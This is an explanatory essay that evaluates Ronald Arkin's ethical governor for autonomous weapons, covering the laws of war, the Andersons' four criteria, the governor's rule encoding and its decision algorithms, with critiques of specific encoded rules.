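# Evaluating ethical governors for autonomous weapons: consistency, completeness, practicality and agreement with experts

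## What an ethical governor is and where the four criteria come from

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select targets and apply force to them without further action by a human operator. The definition covers old devices as well as new ones, including a ship's gun in automatic mode that shoots down incoming missiles and a drone that circles over an area until its sensors detect an enemy radar, then dives on it. An ethical governor is a software component that sits between the weapon's controller, which selects the next action, and the actuators, which carry it out. Whenever the controller selects an action that uses force, the governor checks it against encoded laws of war and military orders, then permits, alters or blocks it.

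The main example of an ethical governor is a prototype built between 2007 and 2009 by the group of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech). The system is designed so that the rest of the software looks for targets and pursues the mission, while the governor only checks each proposed lethal action before it can go ahead. Because the governor is largely a separate add-on, an assessor can give it cases one at a time and record its verdicts without firing a weapon. But it relies on other components to describe the scene. If they label a shepherd's stick as a rifle, the governor can apply its rules correctly and still allow a civilian to be killed.

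Arkin took the name from James Watt's governor for the steam engine, in which two weighted arms spin with the engine's shaft. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and a linkage closes the steam valve. As it slows, they drop and the valve opens again. This keeps the engine within limits its builder chose, and Arkin wanted a governor that would keep a robot's behaviour within ethical limits. The comparison fits the device's purpose better than its workings. Watt's governor responds to one physical quantity, shaft speed, and corrects the engine after it starts running too fast. An ethical governor has to classify an action from uncertain evidence before the weapon fires, because no sensor measures lawfulness and nobody can correct a shot afterwards.

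### The law and the orders

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, regulate the conduct of hostilities. Many of these rules are written in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their First Additional Protocol of 1977, and many also bind states as customary law. Four principles matter most for an ethical governor.

- **Military necessity.** A force may use only the violence that it needs for a legitimate military purpose. Necessity does not excuse what another rule forbids.
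- **Distinction.** Attackers must direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers who surrender, or whose wounds put them out of action, gain it. Arkin calls this principle discrimination.
- **Proportionality.** An attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage anticipated.
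- **Precautions.** Those who plan an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose the weapon and the moment likely to do least harm to civilians, give warning where circumstances permit, and call the attack off if the target proves unlawful.

Suppose a mortar crew is firing on a town from the yard of a farmhouse, and a family is inside the house. Silencing the mortar is a legitimate purpose, so the attack meets the requirement of necessity. Because the crew are combatants and the family are not, an attacker may aim at the yard but not at the family. If the blast is likely to kill people indoors, whether the attacker may go ahead depends on how many people it would kill and how much the mortar matters to the fight. As a precaution, the attacker should use a smaller munition if one would do the job, or wait if the family is about to leave.

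Rules of engagement are orders from a military authority that set when and how its forces may use force, and they change with the mission. They can restrict force more than the law does, but they cannot permit what the law forbids. In the farmhouse case, they might forbid any strike within 200 metres of a dwelling without a brigade commander's approval. The strike would then be forbidden without that approval, even though it would be lawful.

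A programmer would have to handle these rules in different ways. Distinction is an absolute prohibition, because no military advantage makes it lawful to target a civilian. Proportionality requires weighing expected outcomes, but the treaty text gives no scale for doing so. The rules do have a partial ordering. Proportionality is weighed only if the target is lawful, and a command to attack has no force if the attack is illegal. A governor's designers can build on this ordering, which many ethical theories lack.

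### Arkin's reason for building one

Arkin developed the governor because he thought robots could be more ethical than soldiers. In November 2008 he told *The New York Times* that his research hypothesis was that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can", and he later set out the justification for a governor and an architecture for it in his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He argued that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire where a frightened soldier would shoot first. It also feels no anger or desire for revenge, and it may have better sensors than human eyes. People under stress tend to discard information that contradicts what they expect to see, and a robot need not do this.

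Each of these points identifies a cause of human error that a machine would avoid. None shows that a machine can tell a combatant from a civilian, and a weapon that misreads a scene may do as much harm as a frightened soldier who misreads it. Arkin is therefore right to call his claim a "hypothesis". Testing it would require comparing the rate of violations by soldiers with the rate by governed weapons in similar engagements, and neither rate is easy to obtain. Because a weapon that never fires commits no violations, a low rate is meaningful only if the weapon also uses force when force is lawful and its commander needs it.

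The work had little funding. Communications of the ACM reported that Arkin proposed a three-part project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years. The first year was for surveying military people, roboticists and policy makers on the use of lethal autonomous robots, the second for design, and the third for building and testing a proof of concept. Arkin called the project "a hard sell", and the magazine's reporter found it unclear when, if ever, the Department of Defense meant to use the system. The system is a research demonstration, so an assessor should not expect the evidence that would come with a fielded weapon.

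### Theories that judge actions

Arkin's governor has an action-based architecture, which means it evaluates individual actions by rules or calculations without considering the character or motives of whoever acts. The term "action-based" comes from moral philosophy by way of machine ethics, a small field that tries to make the behaviour of machines themselves ethically acceptable. Philosophers commonly sort ethical theories into three families, two of which are action-based.

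In theories of consequences, an act is right if its results are good enough. The standard example is hedonistic act utilitarianism, which goes back to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. It holds that the right act is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. The computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson turned this theory into a program named Jeremy. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes how it works. For each person an action affects, the user enters how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be, from 2 to −2, and how likely it is. The program converts the likelihood to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products for each action, and picks the action with the highest total.

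Critics often raise a case in which killing one person would very probably save five others. On Jeremy's scale, each of the five contributes 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and the victim contributes −1.6, so the killing scores 5 × 1.6 − 1.6 = 6.4. Doing nothing reverses every sign and scores −6.4, so the program would recommend the killing. Most ethicists hold that this answer is wrong, even though the arithmetic is correct.

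Theories of duty judge an act by whether it fits a rule or principle, whatever its results. The usual example is Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, under which people should act only in ways they could will everyone to act. Borrowing money on a false promise to repay fails this test, because if everybody did it, no lender would believe such promises. These theories protect rights well, but critics complain that they can ignore consequences.

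Theories that are not action-based start from character. Virtue ethics, whose main source is Aristotle, asks what sort of person to be, and its answers include courage, justice and restraint. Armies rely on something like it when they train soldiers in honour and self-control, but it is harder to use for a machine. Anderson and her co-authors chose the action-based approach because it supplies one or more principles to guide each action, whereas other approaches do not clearly specify the correct action. A defender of virtue ethics can define the right act as whatever a virtuous person would do in the circumstances, but to compute this a programmer would need a model of the virtuous person, and building that model raises the original problem of specifying the right act. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2009) gave a plainer reason for the same choice, which was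 that they were concerned with what machines do, not with what machines are.

### The four criteria

Anderson, Anderson and Armen listed four qualities that a good action-based ethical theory should have. They credited the list to "We Are Our Values", a chapter Susan Anderson wrote for a 1999 philosophy book. The list predates the group's papers on machines, which began to appear in 2004, and was not written with weapons in mind. The table paraphrases each quality and adapts it to a governor.

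| Criterion | For an ethical theory (Anderson and colleagues) | For an ethical governor |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It never makes the same action, in the same circumstances, both right and wrong | It never reaches contradictory verdicts on the same facts |
| Completeness | It gives guidance in any ethical dilemma we might face | It reaches a verdict in every situation it can meet |
| Practicality | People are able to follow it | It can reach its verdict in time, with the information and computing power it will have |
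| Agreement | What it requires and forbids matches the intuition of expert ethicists | Its verdicts match those of qualified people who judge the same cases |

The words "complete" and "consistent" have another meaning in the papers. In the branch of machine learning that the group used, a learned rule is complete if it covers all the positive examples in its training data and consistent if it covers none of the negative ones. A rule can be both and still leave a new situation undecided.

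Anderson and colleagues tried the criteria on two theories. Utilitarianism is consistent and complete and can be made practical, but it fails on agreement, as the case of the one and the five shows. The other theory came from W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who in 1930 proposed seven duties: to keep promises, make amends, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve oneself. Each is a *prima facie* duty, one that binds unless a stronger duty overrides it. Most people find the list sensible, but Ross gave no method for settling conflicts between duties and left them to intuition.

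Anderson and Anderson illustrate the gap with a domestic example. You have promised to clear your elderly parents' gutters today, but as you leave, a friend you owe a favour calls from a broken-down car. One duty makes it right to drive to your parents and another makes it wrong, so the theory is inconsistent. It is also incomplete, because it doesn't single out any action as correct, and impractical, because nobody can follow it. It can also disagree with experts, because you can call whichever duty suits you the stronger one and so justify an act that any expert would condemn. The theory fails all four criteria because it has no procedure for resolving conflicts between duties. The group supplied one, which a program learned from medical cases where ethicists agree.

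A governor can fail in the same way. Suppose it has an order to destroy a bridge and a prohibition on attacks that would kill too many civilians, and a column of refugees steps onto the bridge. Both rules apply. Unless the designers have specified which one prevails, the governor, like Ross's reader, has no rule for choosing between them, and it has no intuition to fall back on.

A machine needs all four qualities because it lacks that fallback, while people get by with less. People who hold a muddled theory correct it as they go by noticing the contradiction, thinking again or asking someone. Software executes what its designers wrote. If two of its rules conflict, the outcome may depend on the order in which the program reads them, and a test passed before an update may no longer be valid after it. If no rule covers a situation, the weapon will still do something, even if that is only to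 hold fire. A correct verdict is useless if it comes after the missile has been launched. A governor that is wrong about a class of cases will be wrong every time the class comes up, in every weapon that carries a copy.

All four criteria are needed, because some worthless designs would pass three of them. A governor that blocks every attack, or one that permits every attack, is perfectly consistent, has a verdict for every situation and needs no time to reach it. Only a comparison with expert judgement exposes the flaw. A governor that rules only on textbook cases could agree with the experts but give no verdict in most of a battle. One that needs an hour to simulate the movements of every bystander might reach the right verdict each time, but too late to be useful in nearly every case.

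The agreement criterion also sets a different standard from Arkin's hypothesis. Arkin compares the robot with soldiers as they behave in combat, while the agreement criterion compares it with qualified people, such as lawyers, who have time to consider each case. A governor might break the law less often than soldiers in combat do and still differ from the lawyers' verdict in one case out of ten. Whether that is good enough is a policy question, and an assessor should report the two comparisons separately.

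### From the bedside to the battlefield

Applying the criteria to weapons is a substantive change, because the group built its first systems to advise people. Anderson and her co-authors gave four reasons for starting with advisers. An adviser can serve a small group of users in limited circumstances. The public will accept advice from a machine more readily than action by one. A human user can supply the facts the program needs. Where ethicists disagree, the program can leave the decision to the user.

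Most of this support is missing when a governor controls a weapon that acts alone. The governor has to handle whatever circumstances arise on the battlefield. It depends on sensors for the facts, and sensor data do not establish that a man is a combatant or that a house is empty. Anderson and colleagues could treat practicality as mainly a matter of calculation because they assumed that the machine would have the same data as a person applying the theory. For a governor, obtaining the data may well be the hardest part, so the practicality criterion has to include it. Designers can restore some of the missing support by letting the governor refer doubtful cases to an operator, provided that the radio link works and the operator has time to answer.

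Disagreement among ethicists is a more serious problem. The group chose medical ethics partly because ethicists agree more there than in other areas. Anderson and Anderson concluded that machines should probably not act at all where ethicists have reached no consensus, even if that means doing without machines that some people would like to use. They regarded completeness in an ethical theory as a goal to work toward, not something to expect now. Requiring consensus would rule out many uses of autonomous weapons, since philosophers disagree about much of the ethics of killing in war.

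Arkin's approach partly avoids this problem. His governor enforces rules that states have already agreed on, so its designers do not have to settle the ethics of war, and the relevant experts are military lawyers and commanders more than moral philosophers. This narrows the task, but an attack can comply with every legal rule and still be wrong. Experts can also still disagree about how the rules apply. Nearly every state accepts that civilian harm must not be excessive, but two competent lawyers with the same file can give different answers about how many deaths in the farmhouse would be excessive.

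## Writing the laws of war and orders as machine rules

Before a governor can apply a legal rule, a programmer has to rewrite it as a condition that a computer can evaluate as true or false. Arkin never attempted this for the whole of the law. He told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that his group looked only for the laws of war and rules of engagement relevant to a narrow task, such as clearing a building or countering a sniper. He added that armies should use such systems only in high-intensity war between states, where their performance would be easier to predict, and not in counter-insurgency. Because the rules are selected for a particular task, an assessor needs to know which mission they were written for. A rule set written for an aircraft over open country may lack rules that a ground robot would need inside a house.

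### Responses as sets

Arkin (2009) told the US Army Research Office in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* that a 2007 technical report set out the design and its mathematics. The mathematics is mostly set notation. P is the set of all responses the robot can make, and ρ (rho) is a single response, such as turning left, taking a photograph or firing a missile at a mortar. The subset P_lethal contains the responses that use lethal force.

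C is the set of constraints, and c_k is any one of them. C divides the lethal responses into two groups that do not overlap:

P_lethal = P_l-ethical ∪ P_l-unethical, where P_l-ethical ∩ P_l-unethical = ∅

The l in P_l-unethical stands for "lethal". The governor must ensure that no response ρ in this set reaches the actuators. All other responses in P are permissible, so P_permissible = P − P_l-unethical. P_permissible contains every non-lethal response and the lethal responses that C allows.

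The division changes with the situation. Firing at the mortar in the farmyard may be unlawful while the family is in the house and lawful once they have left. Arkin therefore adds subscripts, writing ρ_ij for a response in situation S_j. The robot represents a situation as pairs (p, λ), where p is a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, and λ is the perception system's certainty that it has the class right. Before each mission, someone sets a threshold τ for each class that matters, and a λ below τ does not count as an identification.

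In this notation, "ethical" means "allowed by C". If the encoder omits a rule about surrender, shooting a man with his hands up falls into P_l-ethical, and a governor that permits the shot meets its specification. A proof that the governor obeys C is useful, but it does not show that C represents the law accurately.

The notation also puts every non-lethal response in the permissible set, so C cannot forbid a robot from blocking the road to a hospital. The encoder also has to decide what belongs in P_lethal. Bombing an empty museum kills nobody, but a rule on cultural property exists largely to prevent it, so the encoder has to count the release of a weapon as lethal whether or not anyone is in danger.

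### Requirements A to E

Arkin set five requirements for any architecture built on these sets. Requirement C is separate from the constraint set of the same letter.

| Requirement | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A | A lethal ρ_ij may result only if C covers S_j | The robot uses no lethal force in a situation that the constraints do not address (refusal by default) |
| B | ρ_ij ∈ P_permissible | Whatever the robot does is either non-lethal or a lethal action that the constraints allow |
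| C | If ρ_ij ∈ P_l-unethical, replace it with the null response or with an acceptable one | The system stops a forbidden action, or swaps it for a stock non-lethal manoeuvre, or keeps the movement and drops the shot |
| D | A lethal ρ_ij needs at least one c_k, taken from the rules of engagement, that obligates lethal force in S_j | Permission to kill is insufficient, because an order must require it |
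| E | A condition on the content of C | The constraints must produce compliance with distinction and proportionality, including the principle of double intention |

The principle of double intention comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer. An older doctrine, double effect, allows an act with a foreseen bad side effect if the person does not intend that effect and the good achieved is large enough. Walzer thought this was too lenient on soldiers, so he added that they must also try to reduce the harm to civilians, even at some risk to themselves. The legal duty of precautions has a similar aim, but Arkin wanted the stronger version because a robot has no life of its own to protect.

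Requirement D departs furthest from military practice. Rules of engagement usually authorise forces to attack a declared enemy but leave soldiers the discretion to hold fire. Under requirement D, authorisation has no effect, so the governor would block a lawful attack on the mortar unless the mission's orders required enemy mortars to be engaged. Somebody therefore has to decide which instances of "may" in the orders become "must". If the encoder converts them all, the robot will attack every eligible target it meets, but if only a few are converted, the robot will hold fire where most soldiers would shoot. The prototype contained the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged", which would have misstated the intent of a commander who meant only to allow such attacks.

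Requirement D also overlaps with requirement A. If an obligation applies in a situation, at least one constraint covers that situation, so a loose reading of requirement A is met automatically. That reading is too loose, because an obligation to engage convoys could apply in a city for which nobody had encoded any prohibitions. Requirement A protects civilians there only if "covers" means that the prohibitions were also written with such a place in mind, and no formula in the design states this.

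An assessor can check requirements B, C and D by reading the program and running test cases, because they refer only to the constraint set C and to what the robot does. Requirement E refers to the law itself, so a lawyer has to compare the constraints with the treaties.

### The constraint record

Each constraint is a short record in a database. The table lists the record's fields in the prototype and gives the entries for one rule the group published, which prohibits attacking targets near cultural landmarks.

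| Field | What it holds | Entry for the landmark rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war or rules of engagement | Laws of war |
| Activity | Whether the rule applies on this mission | Active |
| Brief description | A short name | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | The legal or military text behind the rule | A ban on attacking cultural property, including buildings for religion, art and science |
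| Classification | The principle the rule serves | Not shown |
| Logical form | The condition under which the rule applies | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The classification can be military necessity, proportionality, discrimination, double intention or "other", and the program uses it only to set the order in which it processes the rules. The activity flag lets staff store rules and switch on the ones a mission needs. Operators can also override a rule by switching it off, since an inactive rule has no effect on the governor.

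The origin and the two descriptions are for human readers. When the governor blocks an attack, it can send this text to the operator or the planning software to explain why. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, presented another component, the responsibility advisor, which briefs operators before a mission and tells them about changes to the constraint set.

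This division between text and formula creates a hazard for legal review. A military lawyer may approve the full description, but the program evaluates only the logical form, and no field in the record links phrases of the text to terms of the formula. If a programmer mistypes the formula, the description will still be correct, and the operator will receive a sound legal explanation for a wrong decision. A reviewer therefore has to read both fields and the code that decides when a term such as TargetDiscriminated counts as true.

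### Two memories

The design stores the records in two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war and the standing rules of engagement that apply on every mission. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current operation. Changing long-term memory requires "two-key" permission, in which two people must authorise the change.

Long-term memory contains only prohibitions, while short-term memory contains both prohibitions and obligations. Every instruction to kill therefore comes from a commander's orders for a particular mission. This fits the laws of war, which limit attacks but never require them. Mission orders also cannot cancel a prohibition in long-term memory, just as orders cannot legally override the laws of war.

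The governor can thus refuse orders. Arkin reported that 59% of respondents to the project's own survey thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was a computer-literate American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties, so the figure is weak evidence of what soldiers or the wider public think.

Arkin's group put the laws of war in long-term memory because these laws seldom change, but they do vary from one state to another. The United States has never ratified the First Additional Protocol. It joined the 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property only in 2009, the year the group wrote up its prototype, and has not joined that convention's 1999 Second Protocol. Many of its allies are party to all three treaties. Two coalition members flying the same weapon could therefore need different long-term memories, so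 an assessor should ask which state's law the encoder used.

Switching off a prohibition with its activity flag removes its protection just as deleting it would, so changing the flag on a long-term rule should require the same two key holders.

### Which logic

Arkin's design allowed rules to be written in either propositional or deontic logic. Propositional logic uses AND, OR and NOT to combine whole statements that are each true or false. Deontic logic adds three operators: O(a) means that action a is obligatory, F(a) that it is forbidden, and P(a) that it is permitted. These operators can be defined in terms of one another. Forbidding an action is the same as requiring its omission, so F(a) = O(¬a), and an action is permitted if nothing forbids it.

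The prototype used propositional logic. Each rule's formula specifies only when the rule applies, and a separate type field records whether the rule forbids or demands force. This keeps the evaluation simple but limits what the logic can detect. In standard deontic logic, an obligation O(a) contradicts a prohibition F(a), so a program can search a rule book for duties that clash. In the prototype, the order to destroy a bridge and the ban on killing too many refugees become two conditions about the state of the world. Both conditions can be true at once without contradiction, so only the procedure that applies the rules determines which one prevails.

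Propositional logic also has no way to talk about objects and the relations between them. TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark is a single indivisible statement, and its meaning lies in whatever code sets it to true. First-order predicate logic, which does have variables, could open it up:

∃x [CulturalLandmark(x) ∧ distance(target, x) < d]

In words, some object x is a cultural landmark and lies closer to the target than a distance d. A reviewer can now see that the rule depends on a list of landmarks and a value for d, and can ask for both. In conversation with Weng, Arkin recalled that much of the group's work had used first-order predicate logic, but the published work uses the propositional form. He called deontic logic only one of several approaches, and valued it because a system that uses it can explain its reasoning to a person, whereas a neural network may give good results without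 an explanation.

Some legal rules depend on earlier events, such as whether the enemy ignored a warning. These are also difficult to handle because the prototype recomputes all its evidence whenever the controller proposes an action. Either logic can include a statement like WarningIgnored, but another part of the system has to record the warning and determine how much time was enough to heed it.

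### The governor, behavioural control and the adaptor

Arkin's architecture applies encoded rules in three places. One is the governor, and the other two affect what an assessor sees when testing the governor.

*Ethical behavioural control* puts constraints inside the behaviours that make up the robot's controller. Each behaviour is a small program that turns sensor readings into a suggested response for one task, such as following a route, avoiding obstacles or engaging targets. The behaviour that engages targets would take the farmhouse into account while forming its proposal, and might suggest an approach that spares the house. The governor, by contrast, receives the finished proposal and can only change or stop it.

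Behaviours that are each lawful can still produce a dangerous response when combined. Suppose the engaging behaviour confirms that the line of fire is clear just as the obstacle-avoiding behaviour turns the vehicle. The robot then fires along a line that no behaviour has checked. The governor can catch this because it examines the combined response, but it does not check the facts independently. If the governor and the behaviours rely on the same sensors and constraints, neither will correct the error when a shepherd is mistaken for a rifleman.

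The *ethical adaptor*, which Arkin modelled on guilt, works after the weapon has fired. In the example he gave Weng, a robot carries out a strike that it predicted would do acceptable collateral damage, then finds that the damage was worse. The adaptor makes the robot less likely to use that weapon in similar circumstances, and if such errors continue, the robot stops engaging targets altogether. The 2007 design expresses this as a number that rises with each bad outcome. Once the number passes a fixed maximum, P_l-ethical becomes the empty set, so no lethal response counts as ethical.

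The adaptor can only tighten the restrictions during a mission. Arkin otherwise kept machine learning out of the military system because he feared that a robot learning in the field might start to generalise about whom to target. The adaptor reacts only to harm that the robot observes, so it would not tighten the restrictions if civilians died out of sight under a collapsed roof.

Because of the adaptor, the governor can permit an attack before a bad strike and refuse it afterwards on identical facts. An assessor therefore has to reset the adaptor between test cases or record its state. Behavioural control can also complicate testing by removing unlawful proposals before the governor receives them, so a long run without violations may reveal little about the governor. The group avoided this in its demonstrations by using a controller that had no ethical constraints and proposed to attack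 every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

### The landmark rule beside the treaties

The landmark rule forbids lethal force when the robot has identified the target with enough certainty and the target is near a cultural landmark. The record lists the laws of war as the rule's origin.

The rule's description lists buildings for religion, art, science and charity, and historic monuments, which match a list in Article 27 of the Hague Regulations of 1907. That article requires attackers to spare them only "as far as possible", and only if nobody is using them for military purposes at the time, but the encoded rule omits both qualifications.

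Later treaties protect a narrower class of objects more strongly. The 1954 Hague Convention covers movable and immovable property of great importance to the cultural heritage of every people. It forbids acts of hostility against this property, but a party may waive the duty where military necessity imperatively requires it. Attackers from states that have joined the Second Protocol of 1999 may use this waiver only if the property's function has made it a military objective and no feasible alternative offers a similar advantage. The commander of a battalion or larger force must normally make the decision, and the attacker must give warning when circumstances permit. The First Additional Protocol also bans acts of hostility against monuments, works of art and places of worship that form part of the heritage of peoples.

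None of these texts forbids an attack merely because the target is near a protected building. The 1954 Convention requires whoever holds a protected property not to use it or its immediate surroundings in ways that expose the property to damage. An enemy who parks a rocket launcher beside a cathedral may break that rule, but the launcher remains a lawful target. The duties of precaution and proportionality still protect the cathedral.

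| Case | Under the treaties | Under the encoded rule |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy vehicle stands beside a museum, and a small weapon would destroy it without touching the building | Lawful, if the attack meets the other rules | Forbidden |
| Snipers fire from a historic tower, and there is no other way to stop them | Lawful if the conditions for a waiver hold | Forbidden |
| A large bomb aimed at a distant depot would wreck the museum | Unlawful if the damage is excessive | The rule does not apply |
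| An army lorry is carrying a museum's paintings to safety | Possibly unlawful, since the treaties protect movable property | The rule does not apply unless someone lists the lorry as a landmark |
| The robot itself shelters behind a shrine | Unlawful if this is likely to expose the shrine to damage | The rule does not apply, because the robot uses no lethal force |

The cases of the vehicle and the depot arise from the word "proximity". The published record does not give the distance, and no single distance would suit every weapon. In the prototype's invented weapon data, a chain gun damages structures within half a foot of the point of impact, and a 500-pound guided bomb within 500 feet. If the encoder sets the limit at 300 feet, the rule forbids a burst of gunfire 200 feet from a chapel, even though the chapel would be undamaged, but does not apply to a bomb that falls 400 feet away and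 cracks its walls.

The prototype could apply a better test by checking whether the area a weapon would damage overlaps a protected building. In one demonstration, the governor let an attack on a convoy near a hospital proceed to the choice of weapon and aim, then rejected release positions from which the bomb would have damaged the hospital. In another, enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery, and the landmark rule blocked the attack at once because of where they stood. The descriptions of the two rules differ mainly in what they protect, and nothing in the records shows that the program tested the reach of the blast for the hospital but the position of the target for the cemetery.

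Even the blast test is stricter than the law. Arkin told Weng that releasing a weapon at a legitimate target is illegal if it would damage a mosque or church. Under treaty law, incidental damage to such a building makes an attack unlawful only if the damage is excessive or the attacker failed to take feasible precautions.

The formula's first term, TargetDiscriminated, raises a separate problem. Because it is joined to the rest by AND, the landmark rule forbids an attack only after the robot has identified its target. If certainty falls below the threshold, the term is false and the rule does not forbid the attack. The prototype still holds fire because a separate step requires an identified target before the governor consults any rule. In a system without that step, the rule would not protect landmarks when the robot was unsure of its target. Deleting the term would make the rule safer in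 such a system without changing the prototype's verdicts.

The rule on hospitals shows how an encoder can copy the law faithfully and still misstate it. Its description repeats a sentence from Article 18 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, under which civilian hospitals "may in no circumstances be the object of attack". Article 19 then sets out the circumstances in which that protection ends. Someone must be using the hospital, outside its humanitarian duties, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. The attacker must have given due warning, with a reasonable time limit in all appropriate cases, and the warning must have gone unheeded. Wounded soldiers in the beds do not count as a harmful act, and neither do the small arms taken from them. An encoder could write a rough version of the two articles together:

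TargetIsHospital AND NOT (UsedForHarmfulActs AND WarningIgnored)

Propositional logic can therefore express the exception. Establishing the facts is harder. A camera may show a muzzle flash at a hospital window, but deciding whether the shot came from a fighter using the building or a guard defending the patients takes information and judgement that the prototype lacked.

This gives an encoder a good reason to leave exceptions out. If the governor wrongly refuses an attack, a commander can still attack the target by other means, but if it wrongly applies an exception, the weapon may destroy a working hospital. A stricter rule also fits the survey that Arkin reported, in which 66% of respondents favoured higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers.

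The objection is that the enemy will learn the rule. Fighters who know that a governed weapon never fires near a mosque have a reason to gather at mosques, which puts the mosques and the people in them at greater risk from every other weapon. A commander whose troops are taking fire from a tower may also switch the landmark rule off. Because the activity flag applies to the whole rule, every museum and shrine in the mission area would then lose this protection, whereas the treaty's waiver would have covered only the tower.

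If the encoder keeps the strict version, which bans all attacks near cultural landmarks, the record should list its origin as the rules of engagement, because the ban is a policy. Under the current entry, an operator who asks why the governor blocked a strike will read that the laws of war forbid it, even though a lawyer might well have approved the strike.

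## How the governor reaches a decision, with a worked example

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) presents the governor's design and demonstrates a prototype that applies the encoded rules to a simulated unmanned aircraft. The prototype runs in MissionLab, software from Arkin's laboratory for planning and simulating robot missions. In the demonstration, the aircraft flies a set route and looks for groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks. It carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12s, which are 500-pound guided bombs. Its orders allow attacks only inside two marked areas, called kill zones. One zone contains a cemetery, and the other contains a hospital and an apartment building.

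Suppose the aircraft finds an enemy convoy near the hospital. Its controller proposes an attack, as it does for every enemy it identifies, and sends the proposal to the governor.

### From sensor data to a verdict

Five components handle the proposal.

1. The *evidence generator* takes in the proposed action, the sensor data, the boundaries of the kill zones and any outside intelligence. It turns them into statements that are true or false, such as "the target is inside a kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
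2. The *evidence blackboard* stores these statements where the other components can read them.
3. The *constraint interpreter* receives the active constraints from both memories, looks up each term on the blackboard and works out which constraints are true. In the prototype it is a small logic program written in Lisp.
4. The *collateral damage estimator* looks for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target with tolerable harm to civilians.
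5. The *lethality permitter* is the gate to the actuators. If the interpreter or the estimator rejects the attack, the permitter removes the lethal part of the action and the aircraft resumes its mission. The governor also reports the refusal, so that the planning software or a commander can try something else.

The evidence generator discards information that an assessor might want the governor to keep. The perception system supplies a certainty for each identification, but the blackboard records only whether the target counts as identified. If the certainty threshold were 0.8, convoys identified with certainties of 0.81 and 0.99 would produce the same statement, so neither of the two algorithms that follow would treat the less certain identification more cautiously.

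### Prohibitions first, then an obligation

The algorithm that applies the constraints runs only while the aircraft has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists, and somebody has accepted responsibility. It then takes these steps:

1. Check that the target's identification passes the certainty threshold. If it does not, hold fire.
2. Evaluate every active prohibition. If any is true, block the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, ask friendly forces to take prisoners; otherwise report the problem and replan.
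3. Evaluate every active obligation. If none is true, hold fire and continue the mission.
4. If at least one obligation is true, look for a proportionate way to attack.
5. Attack if the search succeeds. Otherwise hold fire and continue the mission.

In symbols, let D mean that the identification passes the threshold, let f₁ to f_m be the active prohibitions, and let o₁ to o_n be the active obligations. The proposal reaches step 4 only if this formula is true:

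D ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ … ∨ f_m) ∧ (o₁ ∨ … ∨ o_n)

The prototype therefore resolves conflicts between obligations and prohibitions by letting a single true prohibition override any number of obligations. If no prohibition is true, one true obligation is enough, so five orders to attack the convoy have the same effect as one.

The 2009 outline of the algorithm left out the test in step 5. In that version, the program optimises proportionality and then engages the target, although the accompanying text explained that the governor blocks an attack if the search fails. A programmer who worked from the outline alone could have built a governor that attacks after a failed search. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner added the missing test when they reprinted the outline in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* in 2012.

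Both versions have a weakness in the surrender step. The program checks for surrender only after a prohibition has blocked the attack. If the encoder forgot to prohibit attacks on people who surrender, and no other prohibition applied, the program would skip this check and go on to the obligations.

### The search for a weapon and a release position

The collateral damage estimator has its own algorithm:

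1. Start with the weapon most likely to destroy the target.
2. Consider each release position from which that weapon would destroy it.
3. Discard any position that would violate a prohibition.
4. Estimate the "carnage" for each remaining position and keep the position with the least. Carnage covers damage to buildings as well as civilian, enemy and friendly casualties.
5. If that carnage is tolerable for a target of this importance, return the weapon and the position.
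6. If it is not tolerable, or if step 3 discarded every position, repeat the search with a less effective weapon. If none is left, report failure.

The estimator needs data on each weapon to do this. The group invented the following figures for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles.

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Radius for combatant casualties | Radius for civilian casualties | Radius for damage to buildings |
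|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

A blast has the same effect on soldiers and civilians, so the larger civilian radius works as a safety margin. The prototype can handle a chain gun, but the aircraft's listed load for the two missions does not include one.

The estimator also needs a limit on civilian harm. The group used a scale of military necessity from 1 (low) to 5 (high) to represent the target's priority. These values are hypothetical too.

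| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage the governor tolerates (none, low, medium or high) |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Levels 3 and 4 permit the same civilian harm, but a commander who raises a target from 4 to 5 removes the limit. Level 5 permits "high" harm, which is the top band and has no ceiling, so the estimator could never reject an attack on a level 5 target for causing too much harm. Only a prohibition could stop it. The law has no such exemption for important targets. An assessor would have to ask military lawyers whether they would accept the rest of the table.

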